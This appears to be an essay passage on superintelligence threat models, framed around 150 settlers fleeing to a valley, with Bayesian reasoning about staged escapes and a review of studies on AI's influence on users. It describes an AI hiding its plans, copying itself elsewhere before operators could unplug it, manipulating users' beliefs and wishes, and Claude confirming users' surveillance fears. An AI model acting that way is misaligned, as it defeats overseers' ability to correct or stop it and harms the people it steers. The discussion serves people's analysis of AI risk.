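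Their safety would also depend on staying uninteresting. If their population grew by 2 per cent a year, the 150 settlers would have about 7,900 descendants after 200 years and 3 million after 500. By then they would need many more valleys, and some of them would probably want to build machines. To stay small and harmless, they would have to limit births or send their young people away, and discourage some kinds of curiosity, so the superintelligence would shape how they lived even while ignoring them.

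## Whether the way out is already closed

The settlers' plans to hide, defy forecasts or stay uninteresting would be pointless if escape had already become impossible before they set out. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, makes an especially strong claim of this kind. Its author expects creating artificial general intelligence to be the last thing humans do with real agency. After that, "any 'choice' humanity faces will be predetermined", because a superintelligence would understand people better than they understand themselves and could bring about any outcome it wanted. The author admits to being confused about the subject and presents this as one of two views. The other is that people could stay in charge by confining the AI or limiting its abilities.

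One commenter replies that a deterministic universe would also fix every choice in advance, but such a universe would not pick the outcome for a purpose. If a superintelligence had picked the outcome before the settlers tried to leave, that choice would already have made their escape impossible.

### When the way out would close

The claim has three versions, which differ in when the way out closes.

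| The way out closes | What would have to be true | Last chance to act |
|---|---|---|
| Already | Existing records and habits are enough to defeat any later escape | Gone |
| When a superintelligence first exists | Intelligence is enough, whatever sensors and machines it starts with | Before anyone builds one |
| When it has sensors and machines everywhere | It needs physical reach as well as intelligence | Before it finishes spreading |

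The post claims that the way out closes when a superintelligence first exists, but its argument supports only the claim that it closes once the superintelligence has physical reach. A system can't do whatever it wants without some means of acting. On its first day, a superintelligence in a single data centre would have only the satellites, phones and robots that people had already built. It could contact billions of people online, but it could reach a valley without networked devices only through visitors.

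The settlers might not gain much by moving to the valley between that first day and full reach, since they would still be there when the sensors arrived. People who could switch the system off during that time would have a better chance, but only if they knew it was dangerous. *Can we just pull the plug?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI smarter than humans would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until nobody could respond. It might copy itself to computers elsewhere before its operators noticed anything, and they could go on thinking they could stop it for some time after they no longer could.

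### Records that stay behind

The settlers can't erase the records of what they wrote, bought and searched for before they left. Even their anonymous posts might be traced to them, because language models can already match some anonymous accounts to their owners. A superintelligence could therefore have a model of each settler on its first day, even if it were built ten years after they left.

But the model would describe the settlers as they were when they left, and they would have changed since. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation between a settler's opinions in one year and the next is 0.9, and that each year's changes are independent of earlier ones. After ten years the correlation would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the old opinions would account for 0.35², or about 12 per cent, of the differences between settlers. After 20 years they would account for about 1.5 per cent.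 Real opinions probably don't change at such a steady rate, since some hardly shift in a lifetime. There would be no records of the children born in the valley.

Some facts about a person never go out of date, such as an inherited disease or the name of a sister in town. A letter in the sister's handwriting might still sway a settler after 20 years, even if everything else in the file were out of date. Old records therefore make it easier to steer people later, but they don't prevent escape until something exists that can use them.

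### How AI already affects its users

People could also lose the way out early if years of using AI left them unable or unwilling to live without it. The clearest changes so far are in writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in the medical database PubMed, which implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of those from 2024. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that heavy use of a language model increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on the essay question by nearly 70 per cent. When the researchers asked models to correct only the grammar of older essays, the models still changed the meaning.

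*Reactive Writers* (2026) explains AI's effect on what people express as a shift from recalling their own ideas to judging and extending the AI's suggestions. Writing with these suggestions can also change people's opinions. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, some of them with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. The tool moved people's views almost half a point towards its side on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of those who received AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and a general warning that the AI could make mistakes didn't protect people from its influence.

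A more specific warning may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when researchers told people that its training data favoured the opposing party.

AI also seems to have affected speech, though not always for long. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied unscripted podcasts. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve", a word ChatGPT uses often, about 44 per cent more than the researchers estimate they would have without it. Use later fell to 15 per cent below that estimate, as newer models appeared and the word became known as a sign of AI writing. Other words, such as "meticulous", stayed popular. *Model Misalignment and Language Change*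 (2025) found only a moderate rise in such words and no significant rise for "delve", and the researchers say they cannot be sure AI was the cause.

The evidence on moral views is weaker. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot that secretly argued for a stricter or more lenient view. Among the 26 people with data for both directions, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale after the chatbot argued for strictness, and was 4.7 two weeks later. But the chatbot argued for strictness only when the first rating was low, and for leniency only when it was high. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The researchers report that they ruled this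 out, but their comparison ratings started near the middle, where the effect would not have shown up.

Trust in an AI doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026), participants said how they would split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. They rated an AI adviser as much more trustworthy than a human one, but gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice, differences that could be due to chance. When the researchers asked the AI directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation it suggested giving an average of only £36.70, so participants seem to have had more effect on its advice than it had on their decisions.

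Reliance on AI matters more for people who plan to leave. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let people use an AI on a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. The AI users solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had the AI. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated that gap. In a second experiment that corrected this, the figures were 71 and 77 per cent. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent.

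Experienced professionals may lose skills too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or season might explain the fall.

People may also come to prefer talking to AI about their lives. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Preferences barely changed among those who had discussed only impersonal subjects.

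Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found that 992 people came to feel closer to an AI and more willing to take its advice over five days of conversations about relationships. Giving the AI personal information about them did not make them feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions.

The effects found in these studies fall well short of closing the way out. Most are modest, few of the studies lasted more than a month, and about three quarters of the people in Shi and colleagues' study still chose a human at the end. The effects could still make leaving harder. A settler who had always asked an AI how to treat an infected cut or store grain would have to learn both in the first winter, when mistakes would do the most harm.

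### Whether the wish to leave was induced

A superintelligence might want its critics to leave, because in a remote valley they would be easy to watch and unable to influence anyone else. If it had spent years making them dislike the city, their departure would be part of its plan.

The settlers could not tell which of them the superintelligence had influenced just by examining their own motives. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would want to leave without its influence, and 1.5 in 1,000 would with it. Then 50 of the 150 settlers left because of the influence, but all 150 might give the same sincere reasons for leaving.

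Influence could also keep people at home. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers what would happen if a company made its AI assistants slightly more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. The change could weaken people's anger about some grievances more than others, and outsiders would have little way to notice. Someone who might have joined the settlers may never get angry enough to go.

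Even if the superintelligence induced the settlers' wish to leave and so steered them into the valley, it might later lose track of them or stop steering them, and either would be a kind of escape. People founded monasteries and communes long before AI existed, so a wish to live apart is not in itself a sign of manipulation.

### A staged escape

The 2022 post describes a hypothetical benevolent superintelligence that preserves people's feeling of free will, even though their choices are partly fake. A participant in another forum discussion suggests that a superintelligence could give people who hate its rule some robots to hunt and let them believe they were harming it. It could similarly stage an escape by hiding its cameras and choosing which visitors got through.

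The settlers would then have to work out whether their escape was real. Bayes' rule says how much the evidence should change their minds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if staged).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A perfect manipulator makes a staged escape look exactly like a real one, so any evidence is equally likely in both cases and the ratio is 1. Suppose the settlers start with a 40 per cent belief that their escape is real, or odds of 40 to 60. After 50 peaceful years, the odds are the same.

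If the manipulator sometimes makes mistakes, the settlers can learn from years in which nothing odd happens. Suppose a staged escape has a 5 per cent chance each year of a noticeable slip, such as two strangers telling the same life story word for word, and a real escape has a 1 per cent chance each year of a coincidence that looks like a slip. The probability of ten years without anything odd is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, if the escape is real and 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, if it is staged. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, which raises the settlers' estimate that the escape is real to 50 per cent.

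| Years without anything odd | Chance the escape is real, if the only alternative is a perfect manipulator | The same, if the only alternative is one that slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 40% | 70% |
| 50 | 40% | 84% |

A single odd year among the 30 would bring the 70 per cent down to about 31.

The settlers wouldn't know which kind of manipulator they might be facing. Suppose they give a 40 per cent chance to a real escape, 30 per cent to perfect staging and 30 per cent to staging with slips. Fifty years without noticing a slip would raise the chance of a real escape to 54 per cent. More waiting could never raise it above 57 per cent, because perfect staging would look the same as a real escape.

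They would also have to avoid treating everything as proof of staging. If a strange visitor makes staging more likely, a year without one must make it at least slightly less likely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who broke this rule with an AI's help. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk that the AI would distort the person's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and signs that it had done so in 0.048 per cent, or about 720. In one pattern, Claude repeatedly confirmed people's fears that relatives or governments were watching them, until they took all evidence as confirmation. Settlers who worried constantly about staging could reinforce one another's fears in the same way without any AI.

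Better tests would force a manipulator to do more real damage to keep a staged rebellion convincing. If rebels wreck a power station and check whether the lights go out in town, the manipulator has to turn the lights out. If they also check the hospital and the railway, it has to shut those down too. Some things can't be staged at all, such as a harvest that feeds the village. But no test in the valley could show that the settlers were free of domination, because a power to interfere leaves no evidence if it isn't used.

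### The case against foreclosure

The claim that the way out is already closed is hard to defend because no superintelligence exists. Today's AI companies influence their users, but they compete with one another, and none can plan the life of a particular village. Someone could reply that a superintelligence already exists and is hiding, but if it hides perfectly, no observation can be evidence that it exists.

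Observation also can't refute or support perfect staging, so someone who starts by giving it a 1 per cent chance should still give it 1 per cent after a lifetime of watching. Being able to imagine a perfect manipulator isn't evidence that anyone could build one, so any higher estimate has to come from other arguments, such as reasons to think that a superintelligence could steer the settlers reliably and would want to.

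Early superintelligences might also be limited. A commenter on the 2022 post suggests that chaos could make some problems of coordinating people unsolvable for any finite intelligence. On this view, a superintelligence might control politics fairly well without controlling most of humanity. Another commenter thinks that total control, down to the second someone sips water, is physically infeasible, but accepts that a superintelligence could come close enough to reduce human control drastically. Freedom over such small details would help the settlers little if they could not choose whether to stay.

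### Not building one

Yudkowsky and Soares propose preventing the problem by not building a superintelligence. This would be the only dependable way out if a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it, and if people could never verify that they had escaped. They could then rely on their own judgment only before it existed. Unlike a move to the valley, not building it would also protect people who stayed in the city.

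A ban on building superintelligence holds only if everyone who could build it complies. Suppose 20 organisations have the means, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of breaking the ban. The chance that at least one breaks it within 20 years is about 98 per cent. If enforcement cut each organisation's yearly chance to 0.01 per cent, the figure would be about 4 per cent. A ban could work, but only with very strict enforcement for as long as the danger lasted. By leaving for the valley, the 150 settlers would give up most of their influence over whether it held.

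A ban would also give up whatever good a superintelligence might do. One commenter on the 2022 post would rather have large decisions made by a well-meaning superintelligence than by flawed or corrupt officials, and points out that ordinary people don't make those decisions now.

### Building in room to live unguided

Others in the same discussion think people could keep real control if designers made preserving it one of the system's aims. One participant imagines an AI that could manipulate people but does not aim to. It would carry out requests as people intended them, perhaps after checking that a request was not a terrible mistake. Yudkowsky's proposal for stable general rules is another way to leave people room to make their own choices.

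A third suggestion is to give the AI some slack, so that it doesn't act on every small preference. One way to make this exact would be to let it intervene only when

value of the best intervention − value of leaving people alone > *s*,

where *s* is the amount of slack. If *s* is zero, the AI arranges even the second at which a settler drinks, as long as one second is a tiny bit better than another. If *s* is large, it leaves nearly everything to the settlers, including some disasters. Its designers would have to choose *s*, and would have to prevent the AI from shaping people's wishes so that they asked for less slack.

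The post questions whether "leaving humans in control" means anything if a superintelligence could get people to ask for any outcome without coercing them. The designers would have to make the superintelligence treat the human skull as a box that it may not influence. A commenter replies that the aim may be coherent even though nobody yet knows how to specify it. The commenter thinks the box is a useful start but has problems, such as the risk of a delusional AI.

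Verification is also easier before such a system is powerful. Its designers can test weaker versions, which are more likely to make mistakes that people can notice, whereas the settlers could observe only the finished system's behaviour. But a weaker version's good behaviour would be limited evidence of how a system that could recognise the tests would behave.

Another commenter suggests that a benevolent AI might deliberately limit its ability to predict people, because people dislike feeling that their choices are predetermined. This would come closest to the life the settlers moved to the valley for, but it would also leave the AI less able to notice if one of them were secretly building a less considerate rival AI.
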